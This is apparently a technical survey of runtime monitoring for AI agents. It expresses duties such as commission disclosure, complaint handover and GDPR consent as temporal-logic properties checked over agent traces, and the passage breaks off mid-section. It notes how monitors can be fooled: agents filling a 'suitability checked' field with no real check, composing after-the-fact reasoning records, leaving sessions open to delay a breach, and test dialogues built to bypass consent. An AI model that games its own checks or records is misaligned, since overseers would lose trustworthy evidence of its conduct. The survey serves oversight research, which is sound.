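# Expressing normative and judgement-based duties as runtime-checkable properties of AI agents

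## AI agents, their duties and what a monitor can see

Runtime verification checks one run of a system against a precisely stated property, either during the run or afterwards from a record. The program that does the checking is called a monitor. Software engineers first used the technique on conventional programs. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps and act through other software.

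An agent that advises investors or handles personal data works under duties written by legislators, regulators and its own firm. Some concern the sequence of events, such as an adviser's duty to disclose a commission before placing an order. Others require judgement, such as the duty to recommend only what is suitable. Both kinds bind the firm whether a person or a program does the work. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) give an example from agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. US law requires a creditor's stated reasons for an adverse decision to describe accurately the factors it considered, even when an agent contributed to the decision. Less guidance has been written for such systems. When the US bank supervisors revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026, they left generative and agentic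 AI out of its scope.

### An agent and its trace

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as a memory, a computer interface or a web browser. Agents are hard to oversee because the language model chooses which actions to take, how many and in what order while it runs. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) base their whole argument on the possibility that the same agent will take a different sequence of actions each time it is given the same task.

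An agent that gives investment advice might have six tools, which let it read a client's profile, search products, disclose costs, recommend a product, place an order, and hand the conversation over to a person. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that outside software carries out. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, every tool has a name and a schema that specifies which parameters a call may contain. The protocol's specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny a call and that applications log tool use for audit.

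Such a log is the raw material of a trace, the finite, ordered record of what was observed in one run. How much goes into it varies. In *AgentLTL*, a system for checking whether agents follow procedures, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) record step $i$ as

$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),$$

that is, the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the step number. Before each call the model also writes out a "thought", and the record omits it. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, record every input to the model and every output instead, and treat the model's weights and code as a closed box. The choice has consequences. If the adviser agent types "I would go for Fund A" into the chat and never calls its recommendation tool, the client has received a recommendation that a list of tool calls will miss. A full log may still be of little use: Guda and colleagues had logs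 of tool calls in their deployment, but could not trace them to the decisions they belonged to.

A monitor works on propositions rather than raw log entries. Propositions are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the agent places an order". A component called the labeller decides which propositions hold, and it may be a few lines of code, a classifier or another language model. Here is an invented run of the adviser agent with its labels.

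| Step | Record | Propositions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads profile: cautious, needs the money in three years | profile obtained |
| 2 | Searches bond funds; result lists Fund A and Fund B | none |
| 3 | Recommends Fund A | recommendation |
| 4 | Client writes: "Nobody ever answered my letter about the fees" | complaint |
| 5 | Discloses costs of Fund A, including a 1.5% commission | commission disclosed |
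| 6 | Places order for Fund A | order |
| 7 | Hands over to a person, with the client's message | complaint passed on |
| 8 | Session closes | end of session |

Code can label step 6 from the name of the tool, but labelling step 4 requires someone or something to judge whether the client's sentence is a complaint or a passing remark.

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. It can work online, checking each step as the run proceeds, or offline, from a stored record. Alamdari and colleagues point out that one program can do both, because an auditor can apply the monitor to successively longer prefixes of the log. A monitor in this sense detects breaches, but holding back an order before it goes through requires an additional mechanism.

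### Monitoring, testing and proof

Suppose a duty $\varphi$ allows some sequences of events and rules out the rest, and let $A_\varphi$ be the set of allowed sequences. Model checking, an automatic way of verifying a design, asks whether every possible run of a model of the system lies in $A_\varphi$. Theorem proving aims at similar certainty through mathematical argument, mostly by hand. A monitor has a much smaller question to answer, namely whether the one run $w$ in front of it belongs to the set:

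$$w \in A_\varphi\,?$$

The smaller question is easier to answer, and Leucker and Schallhart stress a second advantage, which is that a monitor needs only the observed behaviour. Model checking needs an accurate description of the system before anyone runs it, and the number of states in that description tends to explode. This difference matters a good deal for software that contains a large language model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes static verification of the whole system as impractical at present, and presents runtime verification as a complement to it, not a substitute.

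Testing is closer to monitoring, since it too examines particular runs, though the tester chooses some inputs beforehand. Leucker and Stolz's course *Runtime Verification* repeats the standard warning that testing can reveal errors but cannot prove that there are none. This limit matters more for agents, because an agent that passed a test may take a different path next time. The model itself may also change. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents for defence staff work, where models are bought-in components that the vendor updates on its own schedule and the user cannot retrain. After an update, earlier test results describe the old model, but a monitor that reads only the trace can stay in place.

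*A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) notes that monitors in general give detailed information about the runs they observe and none about the others. This limited coverage matters less for duties owed to a client. A client who has bought a fund wants to know whether the adviser kept its duties in that sale, and an average over test cases can't show that.

Alamdari and colleagues compared two ways of checking an agent's log for broken rules. In the first, a language model judged the whole log against rules written in English. In the second, a language model only labelled the propositions at each step, and a monitor applied the rules, written in temporal logic. The logs came from three simulated settings: a delivery-planning problem, a cooking game and a set of science experiments. The second method scored higher on a measure that combines missed violations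 with false alarms, and small models used as labellers outperformed the largest models used as judges. However, the reference answers came from the same kind of monitor with perfect labels, so a judge lost marks if it read an English rule differently from its formula.

In another, cleaner experiment, they generated artificial logs that were trivial to label and asked models whether event B ever followed event A, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between the two. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10. The frontier models remained reliable on this simple pattern but did worse on a more complex one. Newer models may well do better, and a model with access to a temporal-logic tool certainly could. Still, there is little reason to use a model for ordering questions that a short program can answer exactly.

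This exactness depends on the labeller. The soundness proof in the same paper assumes a perfect labeller, one that never assigns a wrong proposition or misses a relevant one. If the labeller misses the complaint in step 4, the monitor will apply the complaints duty correctly, but to a run that appears to contain no complaint.

### Obligations and permissions, rules and standards

Deontic logic is the logic of duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out its traditional scheme, which takes obligation as basic and defines the other notions from it. If $\mathrm{OB}\,p$ means "it is obligatory that $p$", then $p$ is forbidden when $\mathrm{OB}\,\neg p$ holds and permitted when it does not. The adviser agent is obliged to disclose a commission, forbidden to send client data outside the firm, and permitted to search the product list a second time. It breaks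 no duty if it never runs that second search.

Obligation resembles necessity in most respects, but necessity entails truth and obligation does not. People and programs violate their obligations, so $\mathrm{OB}\,p$ ("$p$ is obligatory") can hold when $p$ is false. A duty picks out the compliant runs from among the possible ones, and monitoring is useful because some possible runs are not compliant.

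A second distinction, between rules and standards, comes from legal theory. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because the legislature fixes its content before anyone drives. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a court to decide afterwards what it required of a given driver. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) centres its economic analysis on this difference in timing. Rules generally take more effort to create, while standards take more effort to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges the action. Rules also forbid some acceptable conduct and allow some unacceptable conduct, as when the speed limit catches a careful driver on an empty road but permits another to do 50 in fog.

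*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how much detail a norm contains from when someone supplies that detail, so rules and standards differ in more than precision. For monitoring, the timing matters more. A program can apply a rule with forty exceptions if each exception refers to something in the record. But to check even a short standard, whoever writes the check must supply in advance the content that the drafters left for later.

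### Where the approach came from

Monitoring duties draws on three lines of work. The oldest is program verification. In 1977, Amir Pnueli introduced computer science to linear temporal logic, a notation for stating which sequences of steps are allowed. Runtime verification grew out of model checking and took from it both this notation and the method of turning a formula into a checking program. The second line comes from business administration, where researchers compared companies' event logs with prescribed workflows. In 2007, the DECLARE system let them constrain the order of events without drawing up a complete workflow. Elkoussy and Perez name DECLARE as the direct model for their own language. The third line began in the mid-2000s, when computer scientists started writing clauses of privacy statutes, including the US health-privacy law HIPAA, as temporal formulas against which a program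 could check a record of disclosures.

The application of runtime monitoring to language models is recent. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) discusses earlier work that placed a monitor around a language model as an external safeguard, and Kaptein and colleagues list two early systems for agents, MI9 and AgentSpec. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* followed in June 2026 and *AgentLTL* in July. *SoK* describes TemporalGuard, which treats a conversation as a trace and checks policies about its past. By October, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) had examined whether temporal monitoring keeps a measurable advantage on the attack traces in existing security benchmarks, given that most defences in use look at one call at a time. Much of this work is about security or correct procedure. Duties owed to a client raise the same technical questions and some non-technical ones.

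### Six duties for the investment adviser

The firm's agent has the following duties.

- D1: obtain the client's profile before recommending anything.
- D2: disclose a product's commission before ordering that product.
- D3: pass a complaint to a person before the session ends.
- D4: recommend only what is suitable for the client.
- D5: act in the client's best interest.
- D6: never send client data outside the firm, and if it happens, tell the client.

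In the run above, the agent read the profile at step 1 before making a recommendation at step 3, as D1 requires. It satisfied D2 by disclosing Fund A's commission before ordering Fund A; disclosing Fund B's commission instead would not have satisfied it. Under D3, the agent owed the client a handover after step 4, but no monitor could have reported a violation before the session closed, because the agent could still have complied. For the same reason, Elkoussy and Perez check duties of this kind on the completed trace.

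Nothing in the eight steps shows client data leaving the firm, but this establishes compliance with D6 only if the record covers every route by which data could leave. A combination of steps may also breach the duty. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read and an email, which are innocuous separately but may be a leak if the email follows the read and goes to an outside address. The second half of D6, the duty to tell the client, arises only once the agent has broken the first.

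D4 and D5 are standards. The trace records the client's caution, the three-year horizon and the name of the fund, but not whether the fund was suitable or whether Fund B, which came up in the same search, would have served the client better. Alamdari and colleagues concede that a vaguely described behaviour may be hard to capture in a formula. D3 is a rule, but somebody has to interpret the word "complaint" in it.

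## Turning an agent's run into a sequence of propositions

Before any logic applies, software has to divide the log of a run into steps and give each step a type, such as "client message" or "tool call". The labeller then turns each step into propositions, and every later verdict depends on these labels.

### Events and labels

Let $E$ be the set of events that a record can contain, $E^+$ the set of non-empty finite sequences of such events, and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of propositions. A labelling function is a mapping

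$$L : E^+ \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}.$$

It takes the whole run so far and returns the propositions that hold at the latest step. Alamdari and colleagues define it this way, with each event a pair of one input to the model and one output. Their definition allows empty inputs, so an auditor can also treat each sentence of a long answer as a step of its own. From a run $e_1 e_2 \dots e_n$ the monitor receives only

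$$L(e_1),\; L(e_1e_2),\; \dots,\; L(e_1 \dots e_n).$$

Two runs with the same labels therefore get the same verdict, however different the conversations were, so the choice of $\mathcal{P}$ determines which differences the monitor cannot detect.

Here is a short run of the investment agent, with the information that each label requires.

| Step | Event | Label | What the labeller needs |
|---|---|---|---|
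| 1 | Tool result: the profile service returns "cautious, three years" | profile obtained | name of the tool |
| 2 | Agent message: "Of the two, I would go for Fund A" | recommendation | meaning of the sentence |
| 3 | Tool call: disclose costs, product = Fund A, commission = 1.5% | commission disclosed | name and arguments of the call |
| 4 | Client message: "Fine, let's do that one" | client agrees to Fund A | meaning of the sentence, plus steps 2 and 3 |
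| 5 | Tool call: place order, product = Fund A | order; product matches disclosure | arguments of the call, plus step 3 |

A few lines of code can label steps 1 and 3. Step 2 requires a person or a model to read the sentence. In step 4, the reader also needs the earlier turns, because "that one" can't be understood without them. Step 5 depends on earlier steps too, but it needs no interpretation, because code can keep a list of the products whose costs the agent has disclosed and check whether Fund A is on it.

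Designers who can choose mostly prefer code for labelling. Elkoussy and Perez write their constraints directly over the names and parameters of tools, so the recorded call and its response are enough to determine whether a constraint applies. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) likewise checks only what code can read from the agent's actions, and contrasts this with the probabilistic verdicts of language-model judges. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that blocks tool calls made in the wrong order or with the wrong arguments, also checks these deterministically. It still needs a language model as labeller, because the user's task and some of the tools' outputs are in ordinary language. An adviser agent needs one for the same reason, since clients agree, object and complain in ordinary language.

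### Attested fields

A label may be worthless as evidence even if code can read it perfectly. Suppose the order tool has a required argument called "suitability checked", and the agent fills in "yes". This shows only that the model produced the word, because a model can fill in a required field whether or not any check took place.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes structured records in which agents report their own reasoning. It acknowledges that an agent may compose a coherent story after the fact, or write annotations that look right but have no content. The paper defends such records by comparing them to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported, and adds a separate record at the transport layer to check them against. This is a reasonable case for using self-reported records to study how agents behave, but a weak one for using them to assess compliance,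 because the agent under examination writes them.

Compliance checks need attested fields, which are values written by infrastructure that the agent cannot alter. In the run above, the profile service writes the client's risk class, and the order system can write which product was bought and when. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a paper from the company AlphaBitCore, describes an architecture for this in which one component plans, a second authorises each action, a third carries it out and a fourth keeps the record, signing every event and linking it to the one before. Without this separation, Rhodes and Kang warn, "the trace self-attests". Their prototype rejected every tampered trace in 10,000 trials per type of attack, but they add that it does so by construction and that they excluded attackers who can forge signatures.

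Attestation shows who wrote a value and whether anyone changed it later, but the value can still be wrong. For example, a profile service will return "cautious, three years" with a valid signature long after the client's plans have changed.

### C-Trace

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) apply these ideas to data protection in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*. Their system, C-Trace, checks a running agent against four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They reuse existing checking engines and present their method for turning a conversation into a typed trace as their main contribution.

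The trace has six kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. C-Trace attaches to each event $e$ a set of data categories $C(e)$, such as "email" or "date of birth", and a set of purposes $\Pi(e)$, such as "support" or "marketing". The purposes come from a policy file that assigns one to every tool, plus any purpose that the user's request names. An extractor finds the categories by searching messages and tool arguments for patterns. Four predicates then apply:

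- **Consent.** Whenever an event processes personal data for a purpose $\pi$, a consent event for $\pi$ must come earlier, unless the policy lists $\pi$ as a legitimate interest.
- **Purpose limitation.** Every purpose in $\Pi(e)$ must be one that the policy declares.
- **Data minimisation.** For every tool call, $C(e) \subseteq \bigcup_{\pi \in \Pi(e)} \mathrm{necessary}(\pi)$.
- **Erasure.** After an erasure event for a person $s$, no later event may disclose $s$.

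In the paper's running example, a customer tells a shopping agent that they consented to marketing yesterday and asks it to sign them up. C-Trace treats this message as text, because only the application's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in form, can write a consent event. Consent is therefore an attested field, and the monitor blocks the marketing email. For erasure, a clear request in the conversation is enough, but somebody has to decide what counts as clear. As written, the consent predicate requires only an earlier consent, so it would still hold after the customer withdrew consent.

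The data-minimisation predicate checks data against a whitelist that the policy's author wrote in advance. For the shop's support purpose, the list contains the email address and the order number. If a parcel has gone to an old address, the agent may well need the postal address to help, but the monitor will count it as excess. The monitor will also allow an email address that a particular request did not need. The list is a proxy for the GDPR's word "necessary", and the policy's author decided what was necessary once, for all conversations. Kahani and colleagues say that their predicates capture one reasonable reading of the law.

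The policy has three implementations. A Python version enforces it during the run, a version in the policy language Rego lets an auditor replay a stored trace, and a version in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) runs on an independent monitor, MonPoly. Python and MonPoly agreed on all 400 traces in one comparison, and Python and Rego agreed on all 720 in another. This is good evidence against errors in coding the rules, but it does not test the labels, because all three versions use the same annotated events. If the extractor misses an address, all three will miss it.

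The main evaluation used four agents (a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank's onboarding desk), all running on the small model GPT-4o mini and set up never to refuse a request, so that any protection would come from the monitor alone. Each agent faced 400 dialogues designed to provoke a breach, and a separate procedure decided from the trace whether a breach had got through. Without a monitor, attempts to bypass consent succeeded in every dialogue with the shop and the bank, in 68% of those with the airline and in half of those with the clinic. Microsoft's Presidio, which detects personal data in single messages, stopped much of the over-collection but almost none of the consent breaches, because no single message shows whether consent was given earlier.

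With exact extraction, C-Trace let no breach through and flagged no ordinary dialogue. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that this perfect detection follows by construction, so their runs with corrupted extractor output are more informative. They made the extractor drop categories at random to measure missed breaches, and add spurious ones to measure false alarms. The results given here are the worst across the agents and predicates.

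| Extractor noise | Breaches missed | Ordinary dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

The monitor never missed a breach of purpose limitation, but only because the noise affected data categories, not purposes. Random noise is also an easier test than a real extractor's errors, which can be systematic. For example, a pattern that does not recognise Portuguese addresses will miss them in every conversation. Kahani and colleagues concede that they did not reproduce failures such as drift in language. They conclude that the monitor's reliability depends more on extraction than on the policy logic, and their results support this. Labels also involve legal interpretation. When a language model judged the breaches from the text of the GDPR, it agreed with the test's scoring on 99% of the data-minimisation cases but only 71%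 of the consent cases.

### Checking a model's text against expert rules

C-Trace uses pattern matching to find its data categories. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, give the whole labelling task to a language model. An expert writes rules and defines each predicate in plain language. For Singapore's ban on chewing gum in the metro, the rule is

$$\mathrm{InRailway}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathrm{ChewGum}(x).$$

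The labelling model reads a text, lists the people and objects in it, and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown. In the paper's example, Alex chews gum on a train and the gum lands on a stranger's shirt. The predicate that the stranger is on railway premises is true, but whether the stranger chews gum is unknown. The third value is useful because, under the definition of $L$ above, a proposition missing from the set counts as false. The monitor therefore receives the same input when the client did not complain as when the labeller could not determine whether the client complained.

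RvLLM then combines the rules to derive new propositions and queries the original model about them. For example, if the model's answer includes the claim that 15.12 is greater than 15.2, it follows that 151.2 is greater than 152. If the model then answers that 151.2 is not greater than 152, the contradiction reveals the error. The rules cannot express the order of events, so they can test the claims in an answer but not the order in which an agent acted.

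One researcher needed three days to encode 31 of the 53 metro regulations. Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 models on 304 short scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. The models alone caught between 11.8% and 78.3% of the violations, and adding RvLLM raised this by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because the combined system counted a violation if either the model or RvLLM found one. It therefore could not catch fewer violations than the model alone, or clear more lawful scenarios. For six models it cleared fewer, by up to 17.4 points, mainly because of labelling mistakes. With only 24 lawful scenarios, each extra false alarm lowers the share cleared by about four points.

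A test on mathematical inequalities varied only the labeller, using the same rules and the same 23 wrong solutions, all from one small model. RvLLM found errors in 12 of the solutions with DeepSeek-V3 as labeller and in 5 with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. Current models would presumably label better, but the results would still depend on the labeller.

### How labelling errors add up

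Take the duty never to send client data outside the firm. A monitor reports a violation as soon as one step carries the label "data sent out". Suppose the labeller wrongly attaches that label to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of harmless steps, and that its errors are independent. The probability of a false violation somewhere in a harmless run of $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ this is $1 - 0.366$, or about 63%. A labeller that is right on 99% of steps therefore leads to a false violation in most 100-step runs where nothing went wrong. The share is about 10% for runs of 10 steps and above 99% for runs of 500. To keep false violations to 1% of 100-step runs, the labeller may make only about one such error in 10,000 steps. Kahani and colleagues list longer traces among the things they still have to test, and this growth in false violations is one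 reason to test them.

Small error rates at each step can also add up to hide real breaches. Suppose a client complains and the agent ignores the complaint for the remaining 100 steps of the session. If the labeller has an independent 1% chance at each step of wrongly reporting "complaint passed on", the monitor will clear 63% of such runs. For the duty to obtain a profile before recommending anything, a single false "profile obtained" early on disables the check for the rest of the run.

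Assuming that labelling errors are independent is convenient but probably wrong. Labellers tend to repeat their mistakes, for instance whenever a client uses a certain phrase. In the extreme case, an average false-alarm rate of 1% per step could mean that 1% of runs have a false alarm at every step and the rest have none. Far fewer runs would then contain a false alarm than if errors were independent, but the monitor would be useless for the clients in those runs.

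One remedy is to reset the monitor after each violation, so that it keeps checking and can show how often the agent broke a rule. Alamdari and colleagues introduce a variant that does this, partly because labellers are imprecise. False alarms still average one per 100 steps in the example, but a single error no longer decides the verdict on everything that follows. If the firm then acts only on runs with at least three flagged steps, it will wrongly act on about 8% of harmless 100-step runs instead of 63%. Such tolerance may suit a duty to greet clients politely, but it does not suit a duty that one leaked file breaks. Rules about rates may also need a richer language because, as *SoK* points out, ordinary temporal logic over true and false propositions cannot compute a rate over a rolling window.

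A firm can instead have a second labeller re-examine every flagged step. If it also mislabels 1% of harmless steps, independently of the first, only about 1% of harmless 100-step runs end with a false violation. But the firm will miss more breaches, because two labellers that each catch 95% of real leaks will jointly confirm only about 90%. Two language models trained on similar text are also unlikely to make independent errors. Using a model for fewer steps is often better. If code can label 90 of the 100 steps exactly, the probability of a false violation falls from 63% to about 10% with the same model. For the remaining ambiguous cases, Kahani and colleagues recommend that the monitor block the action when in doubt, which reduces missed breaches but interrupts the agent more often.

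### Gaps in the record

Even a perfect labeller can only label what the record contains. Ferguson and Logan (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention Mars rover messages that arrive out of order and lost drone telemetry that produces spurious readings. Agents' logs can have similar faults when a service times out or two servers' clocks are out of sync.

The effect of a gap in the record depends on the duty. If the record omits the disclosure in step 3, the monitor will falsely report that the agent ordered Fund A without disclosing the commission. If it omits an email containing client data, the monitor will report nothing. A firm will probably investigate the false report and find the missing disclosure, but it has no reason to look for the missing email.

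When missing information is detectable, a monitor can withhold its verdict. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out the evidence an operator needs for claims such as "the agent follows policy P", and makes the answer "undecidable" if a required field is absent. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) extends standard monitors so that they avoid wrong verdicts when some propositions are not visible, and lets the monitor choose which propositions to observe with limited resources. For an agent, this could mean calling a resource-intensive labeller only when its answer would change the verdict. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) shows that background knowledge can also help when inputs are imprecise or missing. For example, if the order system refuses every order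 without a prior disclosure, a recorded order implies that the disclosure was made, even if the log lost it.

None of this helps with events that nobody recorded, because, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes, no field can reveal them. The best protection is to make unrecorded actions impossible. Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to change anything, and require it to obtain a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. They prove that every change within a declared boundary then appears in the trace. The guarantee fails if those credentials leak or the boundary is too narrow. For an adviser agent, the boundary has to include the chat as well as the databases.

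### Several agents without a single order of events

So far the steps of a run have had a single order, but there may be no such order when several agents work at the same time and send each other messages. Bollig (2026) gives the example of a code review in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*. A testing agent and a security agent examine a change to a program, and a third agent, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The tests pass, and the Committer learns of this. A later test fails, but the Committer merges the change before the message about the failure arrives. In a log sorted by the time of sending, the failure precedes the merge, so a monitor reading the log would block the merge even though the Committer could not have known about the failure.

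Bollig therefore orders events by possible influence. One event comes before another if the same agent performed both in that order, if one is the sending of a message and the other its receipt, or if a chain of such links connects them. Some pairs of events have no order at all. His logic evaluates each condition from the position of the agent that has to decide. The Committer's condition on the tests is

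$$@\mathrm{TestRunner}\big((\mathit{status} \neq \mathrm{failed} \wedge \mathit{status} \neq \mathrm{pending})\ \mathsf{S}\ \mathit{status} = \mathrm{passed}\big),$$

where $\mathsf{S}$ stands for "since". At the latest testing event that the Committer could know about, the tests must have passed, with no failure and no new round of testing since then.

To evaluate this condition, every agent keeps a count of how many events of each other agent lie in its causal past, together with the latest values it knows. It attaches both to every message it sends, and the receiver keeps whichever information is newer. Bollig proves that each agent's local answer always matches the formal meaning of the condition, and he checked the main theorem in the proof assistant Lean. The overhead is modest for small teams. In the code-review example, the monitor took less than a tenth of a millisecond per event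 and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate scaling test, the data added to each message grew from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 agents. The method requires every message to carry this extra data, which an outside firm's agent may not provide. It also doesn't check whether the recorded values are correct, so a testing agent that wrongly reports "passed" will mislead the Committer.

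For duties owed to a client, the sequence of events an agent could know about and the actual sequence may both matter. Suppose a firm's product-review agent withdraws its approval of Fund A, and the adviser agent orders the fund before the message arrives. A check based on the adviser agent's causal past would correctly allow the order. But the duty binds the firm, and one of the firm's systems already had the information. An auditor judging the firm's conduct needs both the time of the withdrawal and the time the adviser agent learned of it.

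## Writing duties in temporal logic over finite traces

Once a run is represented as a sequence of propositions, a duty can be written as a formula that is true of compliant runs and false of all others. The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, which originally described programs that never stop. Conversations end, so they suit LTLf, which keeps the notation but interprets it over finite traces, changing what some formulas mean.

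### The operators of LTLf

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, note that two temporal operators, next ($\mathsf{X}$) and until ($\mathsf{U}$), are enough to define the rest. If $p$ stands for any proposition, the formulas are

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \wedge \varphi \mid \mathsf{X}\varphi \mid \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi.$$

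| Formula | Name | True at step $i$ if |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ | next | there is a next step and $\varphi$ holds there |
| $\mathsf{X}_w\varphi$ | weak next | $\varphi$ holds at the next step, or $i$ is the last step |
| $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ | eventually | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or at some later step |
| $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ | always | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ and at every later step |
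| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | until | $\psi$ holds at step $i$ or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ up to that point |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$ | weak until | $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ holds, or $\varphi$ holds to the end of the trace |

The four defined operators are abbreviations, with $\mathsf{X}_w\varphi$ standing for $\neg\mathsf{X}\neg\varphi$, $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ for $\mathit{true}\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$, $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ for $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$, and $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$ for $(\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi) \vee \mathsf{G}\varphi$. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1.

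The two versions of next differ only at the last step. Suppose a firm wants every order followed immediately by a confirmation. The formula $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{order} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{confirmation})$ is false on any trace that ends with an order, because there is no next step. If $\mathsf{X}_w$ replaces $\mathsf{X}$, that final order no longer violates the formula. On an infinite trace the two versions are equivalent, because there is always a next step.

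"Eventually" ($\mathsf{F}$) and "always" ($\mathsf{G}$) also behave differently at the end of a finite trace. No later steps remain at the last step, so $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ and $\varphi$ are equivalent there. A firm that wants its agent to keep reviewing a client's profile might write $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{review}$. On an infinite trace this means that the reviews never stop, but on a finite one it only requires the last step to be a review. No finite trace can satisfy $\mathit{review} \wedge \mathsf{G}(\mathit{review} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{review})$, which requires a review at the first step and another one after every review. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) discusses other formulas that only finite traces, or only infinite ones, can satisfy.

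### D1 and D3 on two short runs

The duty to obtain a profile before recommending anything (D1) and the duty to pass on complaints (D3) become

$$\text{D1:}\quad \neg\mathit{recommendation}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{profile}$$

$$\text{D3:}\quad \mathsf{G}(\mathit{complaint} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{handover}).$$

D1 forbids any recommendation until the agent has obtained the profile, and D3 requires every complaint to be followed by a handover to a person. Here are two invented runs to test them on.

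| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | profile | recommendation |
| 3 | recommendation | profile |
| 4 | complaint | complaint |
| 5 | handover | order |

A step-by-step definition is easiest to evaluate by hand. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) defines until this way, and weak until works similarly. The formula $\varphi\,\mathsf{W}\,\psi$ is true at a step if $\psi$ is true there, or if $\varphi$ is true there and either the trace ends at that step or the whole formula is true at the next one.

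At step 1 of Run A, the agent has neither obtained a profile nor recommended anything, so whether D1 is true depends on step 2. The profile label holds at step 2, so D1 is true. D1 is also undecided at step 1 of Run B, but at step 2 the agent makes a recommendation without having obtained a profile, so D1 is false. Obtaining the profile at step 3 doesn't change this.

D3 can fail only at a step where a complaint occurs, which is step 4 in both runs. Run A has a handover at step 5, so $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{handover}$ is true at step 4 and D3 holds. Run B has no handover at step 4 or step 5, so the implication is false at step 4 and D3 fails.

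Weak until lets D1 accept runs in which the agent neither obtains a profile nor recommends anything, such as when a client only asks about opening hours. These runs comply with the duty, but ordinary until would reject them because it requires $\mathit{profile}$ to hold at some point.

One handover at the end of a run satisfies D3's formula for every earlier complaint, even if the agent passed on only the most recent one.

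### Where a trace ends

De Giacomo and colleagues use finite traces because a business process normally reaches one of several foreseen ending states, as when an order ends with the parcel's delivery. An adviser agent that serves a client for months has no comparable ending, so someone has to decide where its trace should end.

Suppose a client complains in the chat on Monday and closes the window. On Tuesday the client returns, and the agent hands the complaint to a person. Monday's session violates D3 if each session is a trace, but the same events satisfy D3 if the trace covers the whole client relationship. If the trace has no end, no monitor can report a violation, because the agent could always hand the complaint over later.

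*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) applies finite-trace formulas to the prefixes of an endless run, using operators that require every prefix, or some prefix, to satisfy a formula. Neither operator works for D3. Requiring every prefix to satisfy D3 would forbid even one step's delay, because the run up to and including the complaint is a prefix without a handover. Requiring only some prefix to satisfy it is too lenient, because any run that starts with something other than a complaint would meet the duty at its first step. Requiring infinitely many prefixes to satisfy D3 would capture the idea that the agent keeps clearing its open complaints, but no finite log could show a breach.

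A better solution for this duty is to record the deadline as an event. D3 requires a handover before the session closes, and the session server can write a $\mathit{close}$ event:

$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{complaint} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{close}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{handover})\big).$$

After a complaint, the session must not close until a handover has taken place. Monday's session now breaks the duty when it closes, whether the auditor examines one day or one year. A record that stops mid-session is not a breach, because weak until does not require a handover while the session remains open. The firm still has to define a session. If the agent controls when a session closes, it can put off the breach indefinitely by leaving the session open.

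### Naming the client and the product

The duty to disclose a product's commission before ordering it (D2) seems to have the same form as D1:

$$\neg\mathit{order}\ \mathsf{W}\ \mathit{disclosed}.$$

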